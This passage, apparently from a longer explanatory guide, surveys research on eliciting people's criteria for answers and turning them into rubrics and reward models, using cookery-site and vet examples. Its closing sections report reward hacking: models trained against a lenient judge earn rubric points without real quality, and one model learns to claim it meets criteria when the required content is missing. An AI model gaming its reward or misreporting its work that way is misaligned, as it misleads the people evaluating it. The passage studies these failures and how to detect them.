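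Researchers can also keep searching for criteria while a model is being trained. In *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025), OpenAI's o3-mini extracted new criteria from eight pairwise comparisons while a smaller model, Qwen-2.5-7B, learned from the resulting rubrics. The smaller model performed better than versions trained on fixed, human-written rubrics or on a language model's overall score. The evaluation set contained none of the new criteria, so the model did not score higher just because it was tested on them. This shows that the criteria were useful for training, but not that they matched anyone's unstated standards.

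### Finding recurring features first and naming them later

A language model that reads one preference pair at a time may miss a pattern that appears only across thousands of pairs. A sparse autoencoder finds such patterns before anyone tries to describe them.

The method begins with embeddings, long lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. It passes them to a sparse autoencoder, a neural network trained to represent each embedding with only a few features and then rebuild the embedding from them. With so few features per embedding, the rebuilding is most accurate if each feature stands for something that recurs throughout the data, such as the use of exact quantities.

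HypotheSAEs, which Rajiv Movva and colleagues introduced in 2025, applies this to single texts with a known outcome, such as headlines and their click counts. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) describes the steps. The autoencoder computes each text's features, and a regression selects the ones that best predict the outcome. A language model then compares texts in which a selected feature is strong with texts that lack it, and explains the difference in words. According to *Position* (2025), a paper on the uses of sparse autoencoders, the resulting hypotheses were better than those from prompting a language model or from older methods based on topics and short word sequences.

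Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, adapted the method to pairwise choices:

1. They subtract the embedding of answer B from that of answer A and train the autoencoder on the differences. It has 32 features, of which about four are active for any pair. A feature might be positive when A has more exact quantities, negative when B has more, and zero when quantities don't distinguish them.
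2. A language model looks at five pairs with high values of a feature and describes what separates the answers. Another model reads 300 other pairs and marks which answer fits the description better. If its marks don't correlate significantly with the feature, the researchers drop the feature.
3. For each remaining feature z, they fit

   P(A chosen) = σ(α + βz + γℓ)

   where σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)) and ℓ is the difference in word count. A large β means that the feature predicts choices even after allowing for length.

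They applied this to seven datasets and found that preferences differed greatly between them. The table shows how much an answer's chance of winning changes, in percentage points, when it has the feature. LMArena was formerly called Chatbot Arena, HH-RLHF is an Anthropic dataset, and the people in PRISM and Community Alignment were instructed to discuss values.

| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change |
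|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold type | +19 |
| HH-RLHF | Gives advice instead of asking a clarifying question | +7 |
| PRISM | Won't express an opinion on controversial topics | −14 |
| Reddit | Offers anecdotes or encouragement instead of guidance | +10 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 |

The researchers tested how much the features capture by using them to predict people's choices. They measured accuracy by AUC, which is how often a model gives A a higher probability in a pair where people chose A than in a pair where they chose B. Guessing scores 0.5. The features averaged 0.672 and a conventionally trained reward model averaged 0.766, so the features achieved about two-thirds of the reward model's improvement over guessing.

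However, this test used the features' numerical values, not their descriptions. The correlation between the two averaged only 0.33, so someone applying the written criteria would probably predict less well. Movva and colleagues also removed questions with objectively correct answers, partly because embeddings are unlikely to capture whether an answer is right. The cookery site would not learn from this method that its readers avoid recipes that don't work.

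For each of five datasets, the researchers compared their ten strongest features with ten principles from Inverse Constitutional AI. Of the 50 features, 43 significantly predicted choices after controlling for length, compared with 28 of the 50 principles. The principles were more general, with examples such as "answer the question directly with specifics", and did not capture the dislike of refusals on LMArena. But when the researchers put both sets into one regression, 21 principles were still significant, so each method identified criteria that the other missed. A site with enough data could sensibly use both.

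### Criteria inside a reward model

Developers who already have a reward model can search for the criteria behind its scores. At OpenAI, Sodhi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models*, did this with a method called ARGO. One language model writes rubrics, and another uses each rubric to judge pairs of answers. Reinforcement learning then favours rubrics that bring the judge's probabilities closer to the reward model's. The measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which for a single pair is

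p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

where p is the reward model's probability that A is better and q is the judge's. If p is 0.9, a judge that gives 0.6 has a divergence of 0.23, and one that gives 0.85 has a divergence of 0.01.

The researchers extracted rubrics from two reward models, one trained on choices by people similar to ordinary ChatGPT users and the other on choices by experts who knew OpenAI's policies. A top rubric for the first model put concrete results, such as code or lists, above accuracy, and described them as "highly valued even if minor inaccuracies". It also favoured a confident tone that accepts the user's premise. A top rubric for the experts' model favoured exact compliance with the request and penalised invented details. Some of these differences may arise because the two groups judged different prompts and answers. A third reward model, for web pages, preferred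 a page with a better layout even though some of its buttons were broken.

Rubrics that ARGO fitted to the reward model's scores were about 76 percent accurate, while rubrics fitted to users' raw choices were about 64 percent accurate. Sodhi and colleagues suggest that the reward model smooths out noise in the choices, but they don't state which labels they used to measure accuracy. If they tested each set of rubrics against the kind of label it was fitted to, the rubrics fitted to raw choices had labels that were harder to predict. A reward model can also smooth away criteria that only a few people use, or add its own errors, so a rubric that matches its scores perfectly may still misdescribe the users' criteria.

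In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025) measured how much a reward model rewards each quality on a list they had drawn up in advance. They had GPT-4 Turbo label the texts in the HH-RLHF dataset, which has 160,800 pairs, for 19 features. The intended targets were helpfulness and harmlessness, and the other 17 features included eloquence and positive sentiment. As in policy capturing, they then used regression to estimate how much each feature added to the reward, controlling for the prompt. They call this the feature's imprint. Training on HH-RLHF raised the imprint of harmlessness from −0.85 to 2.09 and lowered that of eloquence from 1.40 to 0.81, on a scale where rewards run from about −8 to 6.

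Even after this training, the reward model scored the rejected answer higher in 26 percent of pairs. GPT-4 Turbo agreed with people on only 34 percent of the pairs that the reward model got wrong both before and after training, compared with 86 percent of those it got right both times. People may have chosen carelessly or arbitrarily in many of the pairs it got wrong both times, or they may have applied a criterion that neither model recognised. If the respondents can still be reached, an elicitor should show them these pairs first.

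### Whether the criteria belong to the people who chose

All the criteria above predict choices or scores, but Findeis and colleagues warn that several constitutions may fit the same data equally well and that none of them shows what people were thinking.

Suppose the cookery site's readers pick the answer with exact quantities 90 percent of the time and never consider length. If that answer is also the longer one in 90 percent of pairs, the criterion "prefer the longer answer" will predict 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82 percent of their choices. The mistake is visible only in pairs where the shorter answer has the exact quantities, because the length criterion is right in just 10 percent of them. The full log contains about 500 of these pairs, but a sample of 65 pairs from the log would contain only six or seven.

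Several sets of weights can also fit the same choices, as the patient's grid showed. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) therefore keeps every set that fits an evaluator's choices. If no set fits, a weighted sum of the criteria can't account for all the choices. Any sets that do fit still need to be tested on new judgements.

The 34-point penalty for sustainability in Community Alignment is probably a side effect of people rejecting answers that strayed from the point. Movva and colleagues read the examples and found that sustainability was irrelevant to the questions. Hostility to environmental advice seems less likely, since 75 percent of the people described their politics as centrist or left-leaning. A reward model trained on these choices could learn to penalise sustainability even when someone asks about it.

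**Testing criteria on new choices** removes those that fit by luck. A useless criterion has about a 3 percent chance of predicting at least 60 of 100 choices, so around 11 out of 400 useless candidates will do so. Of those 11, probably none or one will succeed again on another 100 pairs. Findeis and colleagues wrote constitutions for two individual users from only 9 and 12 choices, which were too few for this check, so those constitutions are only suggestions. The check doesn't remove side effects. In the cookery example, length would also predict about 82 percent of new choices from the same site.

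**Statistical controls.** Movva and colleagues control for length in their regression, and *Conditional Hypothesis Generation* does the same for any variables the researcher names. This works only for side effects that someone has thought of, and it can also hide a real criterion. If readers want thorough answers, which take more words, controlling for length removes part of the effect of thoroughness.

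Spangher and colleagues apply three further tests to criteria pooled from AutoMetrics, HypotheSAEs and other methods. They check whether a criterion reflects something outside the text, such as the time of day it was posted. They also check whether it predicts choices only through another quality, as when first-person writing predicts choices only because it is common in a popular genre. Finally, they use a language model to judge whether the criterion is a real merit. This last test could wrongly reject a criterion that people use but the model rates as trivial.

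**Edited examples.** Changing a single quality tests whether it causes the choice, as with the editor's drafts. Ryan and colleagues had a language model make outputs worse, and the scores from AutoMetrics fell in 81 to 98 percent of cases, depending on the dataset. The scores stayed fairly steady when edits changed only the wording or order. Revel and colleagues rewrote 1 percent of their dataset in a different style and analysed the texts whose labels for helpfulness and harmlessness stayed the same. Of the features they tested, only sentiment had a significant effect. When the answer people had preferred became less positive, the odds that the reward model would start to disagree with their choice rose by 13 percent.

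These experiments show what affects the metrics and the reward model's scores, but people did not choose between the edited texts in either study. The cookery site could ask new readers to choose between an answer with exact quantities and a version of the same length that uses phrases such as "a little flour" instead. If about half the readers pick each version, exact quantities were probably a side effect as well.

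None of these studies directly showed the criterion to the person who made the choice. The closest evidence comes from the Community Alignment dataset, where some people had written down why they preferred an answer. Movva and colleagues used a language model to compare 5,000 of these explanations with the four features active in the same pair. It classified 60.4 percent as matching at least one of those features, and 33.3 percent as matching at least one of four random inactive features.

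The comparison makes the features look better than they should. Active features describe real differences between the two answers, so any explanation that mentions a real difference is likely to match one, whether or not that difference affected the choice. A fairer baseline would use active features that don't predict choices. The explanations may also be wrong, as the experiments on self-report showed.

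A site that can identify its users could instead ask them to recognise their own criteria, as researchers have done with inferred policies. It would show each user a few of their past choices and several possible criteria, including some that describe the same answers but don't predict that user's choices. If users select the predictive criteria no more often than the others, the test provides no evidence that they know which criteria they use.

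The site should test criteria on individuals because a criterion that describes a group may be wrong for many people in it. In Community Alignment, people chose answers with bullet points more often than answers in paragraphs overall, but Movva and colleagues estimate that 18 percent of people preferred paragraphs.

Asking people would also show whether they want a chatbot to follow the criterion. On LMArena, users tended to vote against refusals, often in favour of toxic content. Movva and colleagues reversed the labels on 1,000 of these comparisons and retrained a reward model. Its accuracy on a safety test rose from 8.9 to 46.2 percent (chance is 25 percent), and its other results did not change significantly. They had good reasons for the change, but the new labels record the researchers' judgement, and some of the users may well have wanted the responses they voted for.

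## Building a reward model from elicited criteria

An elicitor may now have an interview transcript, a list of criteria, stated weights and a record of choices. A reward model has to turn this material into one number for each answer. The four main ways to build such a model can rank the same two answers differently.

Suppose a vet wants a chatbot to answer pet owners' messages as she would. In an interview, she says a good answer states how urgent the problem is, lists the possible causes and explains what the owner can do at home. She has also picked the answer she prefers in each of 150 pairs.

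### Four constructions

| Construction | What it needs | How it scores an answer | Where it is likely to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript judge | The interview | A language model reads the transcript and estimates whether she would approve | Criteria she never mentioned, which the model may replace with its own preferences |
| Summed rubric | Written criteria and stated weights | A language model checks each criterion, and a program adds up the points | Inaccurate weights, and easy points that make up for a serious omission |
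| Fitted weights | Written criteria and choices | As above, but a regression finds the weights that best predict her choices | Too few choices, or criteria that usually occur together |
| Hybrid | Written criteria and many more choices | A neural network reads the answer, and its output is added to the weighted criteria | Accidental features of the chosen answers |

The transcript judge takes the least work and keeps exceptions that a short list would lose, such as a remark that she would never suggest home care for a newborn kitten. Blair and colleagues built their reward models for the simulated farm this way. But the developer can't see how much any remark affected the score, and switching to a newer language model may change the scores.

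A summed rubric is easier to inspect and correct. Its usual formula is

r = Σ wᵢsᵢ / Σ wᵢ

where sᵢ is 1 if the answer meets criterion i and 0 if it doesn't, and wᵢ is the stated weight. The fitted version uses the same criterion scores but takes its weights from her choices. Neither version can reward a criterion that is missing from the list.

The hybrid can, because it adds a term for everything else in the text:

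r = Σ wᵢsᵢ + g(answer)

Here g is the output of a neural network trained on the same choices. A flexible network could also learn the listed criteria, which would leave the weights without a clear meaning. To prevent this, the developer can penalise large values of g during training, so that g mainly accounts for choices the criteria don't predict.

### One pair of answers, two rankings

The vet divides 100 points among her criteria. For each criterion, the elicitor then shows her 50 pairs of answers that differ only in whether they meet it. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the criterion's fitted weight is the logarithm of the odds that she picks the answer that meets it. For urgency, she picks that answer in 45 of the 50 pairs, so the weight is ln(45/5) = 2.20.

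| Criterion | Stated points | Times she picked the answer that meets it | Fitted weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| States how urgent the problem is | 40 | 45 of 50 | 2.20 |
| Lists possible causes | 35 | 30 of 50 | 0.41 |
| Explains home care | 25 | 35 of 50 | 0.85 |

An owner writes that his cat keeps straining in the litter tray and producing nothing. Answer A tells him to take the cat to a vet at once and says no more. Answer B lists possible causes and suggests extra water and a quiet room, but doesn't mention urgency. The stated weights give A 40 points and B 60. The fitted weights give A 2.20 and B 1.25, which implies a 72 percent chance that she prefers A.

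The fitted weights are probably closer to her judgement, but 150 choices are too few to be sure. The 95 percent confidence interval for A's lead runs from about −0.3 to 2.2, so B could still be her choice. Showing her some pairs like A and B would be the quickest way to find out.

The hybrid could raise or lower the predicted chance that she prefers A. If the network has learned that she dislikes home remedies in a possible emergency, it might subtract 1 from B's reward, which would raise the chance to 87 percent. If it has learned only that longer answers tend to win, it might add 1 to B's reward, which would lower the chance to 49 percent. The developer needs new choices to tell these cases apart, including some in which the longer answer is worse.

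### Whether a score measures what its label claims

Fitted weights are informative only if each criterion's score measures that criterion. ArmoRM, a public reward model, has 19 outputs, called heads, with labels such as "helpfulness" and "safety". A small network sets the weight of each head based on the prompt, and the reward is the weighted sum of the heads' scores.

An informal audit that has not been peer reviewed tested each head separately. On 800 pairs from HH-RLHF, only the readability head met the audit's standard, which included ranking the answer people chose higher at least 65 percent of the time. The safety head did so 52 percent of the time and the helpfulness head 43 percent. On RewardBench, where most pairs isolate one ability, 17 of the 19 heads met the standard.

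The audit then used human ratings to find pairs that differed by at least two points on one quality and by at most one point on the others. The verbosity head ranked 95 percent of the verbosity pairs correctly, compared with 39 percent on HH-RLHF. For complexity, accuracy rose from 38 to 86 percent, though on only 35 pairs.

The poor results on HH-RLHF are therefore weak evidence that the labels are wrong. Annotators there chose the more helpful or less harmful answer, and a verbosity score can be accurate without predicting that choice. But the matched pairs also showed that the scores are less distinct than their labels suggest. On 200 pairs that differed mainly in helpfulness, the helpfulness head was right 67 percent of the time, while the engagement and safety heads were right 72 and 71 percent of the time.

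The vet's developer should run the same kind of test before fitting any weights. If she says two answers differ only in how well they explain home care, their home-care scores should differ and their other two scores should be roughly the same.

### CoVal: criteria from a crowd

Many reward models have to represent a large number of people. Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026), in *CoVal*, a project at OpenAI, collected criteria from about 1,000 participants in 19 countries. The prompts concerned contested matters, such as whether a universal basic income would help the American economy. The procedure had four steps:

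1. Each participant saw up to 20 prompts and ranked four possible answers to each.
2. They rated six criteria for each prompt from −10 to 10. A positive rating meant that an answer should do this, a negative one that it should avoid it, and the size showed how much the participant cared.
3. They could also write criteria of their own and rate them. Other participants did not see these.
4. Language models removed unusable entries, such as "I like this" and demands that contradicted themselves. This left 986 prompts and around 15,000 criteria.

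The full version of the dataset keeps all these criteria, about 15 per prompt, even when they conflict. For every criterion an answer satisfies, a program adds

mean rating × (number of raters)^(1/4)

and then divides the total by the highest achievable score. A criterion that 16 people rate at 6 on average contributes 6 × 2 = 12. One that a single participant wrote and rated at 10 contributes 10. The fourth root gives widely rated criteria some extra weight, but one enthusiast can still count for nearly as much as 16 moderate supporters.

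The core version is much shorter. A language model, with human review, rewrites the criteria as positive requirements and merges duplicates. It then selects up to four with high ratings that are compatible with one another. An answer's score is the proportion of these it satisfies.

To test the scores, the researchers had 982 people rank new answers to 140 of the prompts. Of these, 685 had taken part before and 297, from 31 countries, were new. Each prompt had three answers: the crowd's original favourite, a rewrite that incorporated up to three of the criteria, and a rewrite that aimed only at general helpfulness and clarity.

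People preferred the answer with the higher score in a little over 60 percent of individual comparisons. Averaging everyone's rankings gave one crowd ranking per prompt. The full scores matched its order for 75 percent of pairs, and the core scores for 76 percent.

The individual figure is lower because people disagree, so no single score can match them all. Suppose that in each pair, 70 percent of people prefer the same answer. A score that ranks the majority's answer higher in three pairs out of four will match 0.75 × 0.7 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 60 percent of individual choices. Even a score that did so in every pair would match only 70 percent. Averaging the rankings removes this disagreement before the comparison, so the higher figure shows how well CoVal predicts the crowd's overall order, and the lower one shows how well it predicts an individual's choices.

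On the original answers, agreement with the crowd was only 61 percent for the full version and 58 percent for the core, although the same participants had supplied the criteria after reading those answers. Hitzig and colleagues caution against comparing the two studies and point out that the original answers had a wider range of scores. But a wider range should have made prediction easier, since they also found that larger gaps in score predict preferences better. The result may have been better on the new answers because one of them had extra material chosen from the rubric, so anyone who liked the additions would have confirmed the score.

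### What pooling removes

The core version leaves out criteria that conflict, including some that many people support. In one prompt, a manager asks how to avoid hiring women as leaders without being sued. The full version includes stating a clear moral objection and keeping a neutral, non-judgemental tone, both with positive average ratings. The core version includes neither. Its four criteria are to warn about the law, challenge the stereotype, give the business case for women leaders and not encourage men-only advertising. Two answers that meet all four get the same score, even if one condemns the manager and the other avoids judgement.

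The full and core scores agreed on about 90 percent of pairs in the validation study, so the omissions seldom mattered there. But all three answers to each prompt came from the same favourite, so they may have differed little on the points people dispute. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the core version often reflects their participants' dominant views.

Opposite ratings can also cancel out in the full version, as the editor's preferences for short and long articles did. If eight people rate "take a clear position" at 8 and eight others rate it at −8, the criterion contributes nothing.

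A developer can avoid this by keeping a shared list of criteria but separate weights for each person or group. Suppose one answer scores 0.9 with a group that makes up 60 percent of users and 0.2 with everyone else, while another scores 0.6 with both groups. The first has the higher average, 0.62 against 0.60, but a developer who wants to avoid answers that a large minority dislikes would choose the second. Someone has to make that decision anyway, and separate weights at least make it visible.

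### Criteria that change during grading

CoVal's participants rated criteria after reading and ranking the answers. This order matters because people revise their standards as they grade. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) named this criteria drift in *Who Validates the Validators?*, a study in which nine people who build products with language models used EvalGen, a tool for writing automatic checks. GPT-4 suggests criteria, the user edits them and marks outputs as good or bad, and the tool keeps the checks that best match those marks.

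Most participants worked on 100 tweets, from which GPT-3.5 Turbo had to extract up to three well-known people or other entities. They had up to 40 minutes and thought aloud throughout. Their criteria changed in two ways:

- Five participants wanted to add criteria when they met a new kind of bad output.
- Five reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two of them had at first required every extracted entity to be a proper noun. After seeing how often the model broke this rule, they wanted to require it only of most entities.

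One participant twice marked an output as bad just to be consistent with earlier marks, without believing it was bad. A reward model trained on data like this would learn a standard the participant no longer held.

The results don't show whether criteria eventually settle, because only nine people took part and they worked for less than an hour. Shankar and colleagues doubt that more time would have helped, since participants were adapting their criteria to the outputs in front of them. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) also raises the possibility of overfitting, in which people adjust their criteria to the quirks of a few outputs. It found that some themes in experts' and lay users' criteria became less common once participants had outputs to review.

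Two kinds of change therefore need different treatment. If the vet notices that the chatbot never asks a pet's age and adds that as a criterion, she has probably found something she cares about. If she relaxes a rule because the chatbot keeps breaking it, she may only be getting used to a fault, and the reward model would then stop correcting that fault.

*Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues, 2026) shows why revising criteria with experts is hard to organise. One researcher spent 12 weeks inside a university team building a chatbot to advise lecturers on teaching. The developers wrote the criteria with teaching specialists and discussed revisions in weekly meetings. The specialists grew tired of repetitive tasks, and some found it difficult to design criteria because they knew little about AI. The team combined the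 specialists' reviews with its own judgement and a language model's scores.

van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026), in *Results-Actionability Gap*, interviewed 19 people who develop such products. Many had evaluation results but couldn't turn them into improvements, because they couldn't tell whether the prompt, the retrieval of documents or the model itself had caused a failure. The same uncertainty affects criteria. When the vet starts to reject more answers, either her standard or the chatbot may have changed.

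A workable procedure should separate these causes without exhausting her:

1. She judges about 20 varied answers before anyone writes criteria. One of EvalGen's users recommended this number after starting with the criteria and regretting it.
2. The elicitor writes each criterion with one answer that meets it and one that doesn't, and gives the list a version number.
3. She grades further answers on each criterion separately. When she changes one, the elicitor records the old wording, the new wording, her reason and the answer that prompted the change.
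4. A language model applies both wordings to all the earlier answers. If they give different results on 15 out of 200, she grades only those 15 again.
5. At every new version, she also grades the same 20 answers, mixed in with new ones. If her grades on these change, her standard has moved. If they don't, but she rejects more of the new answers, the chatbot has probably got worse.
6. She stops when two fresh batches in a row lead to no changes, and resumes when the chatbot or its users change.

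The developer should fit the reward model only to grades that match the current version of the criteria, and test it on choices made after the last revision.

Shankar and colleagues also found some evidence that choosing criteria by hand is worth the effort. On product descriptions, four checks based on criteria the researchers chose caught 73 percent of the bad outputs. A fully automatic system used nine checks and caught 49 percent, with the same rate of false alarms. On medical transcripts, the two approaches did equally well.

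### Training on rubrics

A developer can use a rubric to train a chatbot by reinforcement learning. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) did this with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on medical and science questions. A stronger language model wrote a rubric for each question from a reference answer. Each item was labelled "essential", "important", "optional" or "pitfall", with respective weights of 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9 in the version that summed the item scores. The small model wrote 16 answers to each question, GPT-4o-mini scored them, and training made the answers with above-average scores more likely.

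In another version, the judge read the whole rubric and gave a single rating from 1 to 10, which did better overall than the weighted sum. The table shows how this version and rewards without rubrics performed on 1,000 prompts from HealthBench, a set of medical conversations for which doctors wrote criteria.

| Source of the reward | HealthBench score (%) |
|---|---|
| Judge's rating, no rubric | 23.9 |
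| Judge's rating against a reference answer | 31.7 |
| Model-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0 |
| Model-written rubric, based on a reference answer | 35.9 |
| Human-written rubric | 34.8 |

Rating with a rubric clearly worked better than rating without one. Criteria that a model wrote after reading a good answer were about as useful as criteria that people wrote. This suggests asking the vet for a few good answers as well as a list of criteria, since the answers may contain criteria she left out. But HealthBench scores answers by written criteria, so this test can't show whether either kind of rubric captured anything that doctors don't write down.

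Removing the importance labels did not lower the score, which was 37.2 percent with them and 38.8 percent without them. Keeping only the essential items lowered it to 34.9 percent. In this experiment, having more criteria mattered more than knowing their stated weights.

GPT-4o-mini was the judge in both training and evaluation, so some of the improvement might come from learning what that judge scores highly. That would help little on difficult multiple-choice science questions, where the best rubric method did up to 7 percent better, in relative terms, than the unaided rating, compared with up to 31 percent on HealthBench.

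### Earning the points without the quality

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured how much of the improvement remained under a stricter judge. They trained a similar small model with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, then had three stronger models check its answers against the same rubrics. Every 25 training steps, they examined the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as satisfied. In medicine, all three checkers rejected 39 percent of these criteria near the start of training and 65 percent by the end. In science, the proportion rose from 63 to 75 percent.

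The training judge repeatedly accepted one element where the criterion required two, gave credit for claims an answer only implied, and treated a related topic as the right one. A stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B, made about one-seventh as many of these mistakes, and the rejected share stayed between 15 and 28 percent without rising.

When the model was trained with the weak judge, its HealthBench score rose until step 200, so some of the early improvement was real. By step 450 it had lost a quarter of that gain. The judge's own score kept rising, so it could not be used to decide when to stop training.

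A judge can apply the rubric correctly and still reward answers that would be judged worse without it. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the medical model's answers before and after training with the stronger judge. Judges given the rubric preferred the trained model on 85.8 percent of prompts, but without it, they preferred the original model on 78.4 percent. When judging without the rubric, they found the trained model's answers more complete, but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise.

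One possible reason is that about 90 percent of the rubrics' weight went to including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only 9 percent to avoiding errors and other faults. It is easier to list what a good answer contains than all the ways an answer can mislead. The vet's three criteria have the same bias, since they all describe content to include. An elicitor can partly correct this by asking her what would make her reject an answer that met all three.

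Adding up the points can also make a model's answers worse. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes a small model trained with a weighted sum of medical rubric scores as its reward. The model's score on HealthBench's detailed criteria rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on separate criteria, agreed on by doctors, that test whether an answer gets the main decision right. When a user wrote "My baby has a fever", the trained model produced nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the doctors' criteria for that case.

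An omission lowers a weighted sum by a fixed number of points, which easy additions can offset. This happened with Answer B to the cat's owner under the vet's stated weights. Length alone doesn't explain the fall, since cutting the answers by 42 percent didn't change the second score.

The proposed remedy groups related criteria and gives points for a group only when an answer meets all of them. Each group also lists failures, such as delaying urgent care, that cancel its points. With this method, the second score reached 36.8 and the first rose to 35.0. The recovery was substantial, but the model still did worse on the main decision than before any training. A drawback of all-or-nothing groups is that an answer that meets three of four criteria earns no more than one that meets none. The problem also depends on the subject. In writing and dialogue, judges without a rubric preferred the model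 trained on the weighted sum.

Models can also learn to state that their answers satisfy the rubric. In *OPD Before RL* (2026), a model did this increasingly often, even when the required derivation or explanation was missing. The mean score fell from 0.83 to 0.40 when a second judge had to quote supporting text for each criterion.

Other methods change the rubric before or during training. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs its defects before training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out a random subset of the criteria at each step, so that the model doesn't keep training on the same rubric. *MetaRubric* (2026) uses the model's errors to revise and reweight the criteria while keeping the original requirements. Automatic rewriting could move the criteria away from what the respondent meant, so she should approve the changes. Putting more emphasis on the written criteria may also make the model lose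 some of her tacit ones.

Language models judged all these comparisons, and they may share blind spots. The developer can test the chatbot directly with the vet, which takes her about half an hour. At intervals during training, the developer shows her 20 pairs of answers without the rubric or any labels. Each pair has one answer from the current chatbot and one from the version before training. If she prefers the older version in 15 or more pairs, which would happen by chance only 2 percent of the time, the developer should stop training and ask her what has gone wrong.
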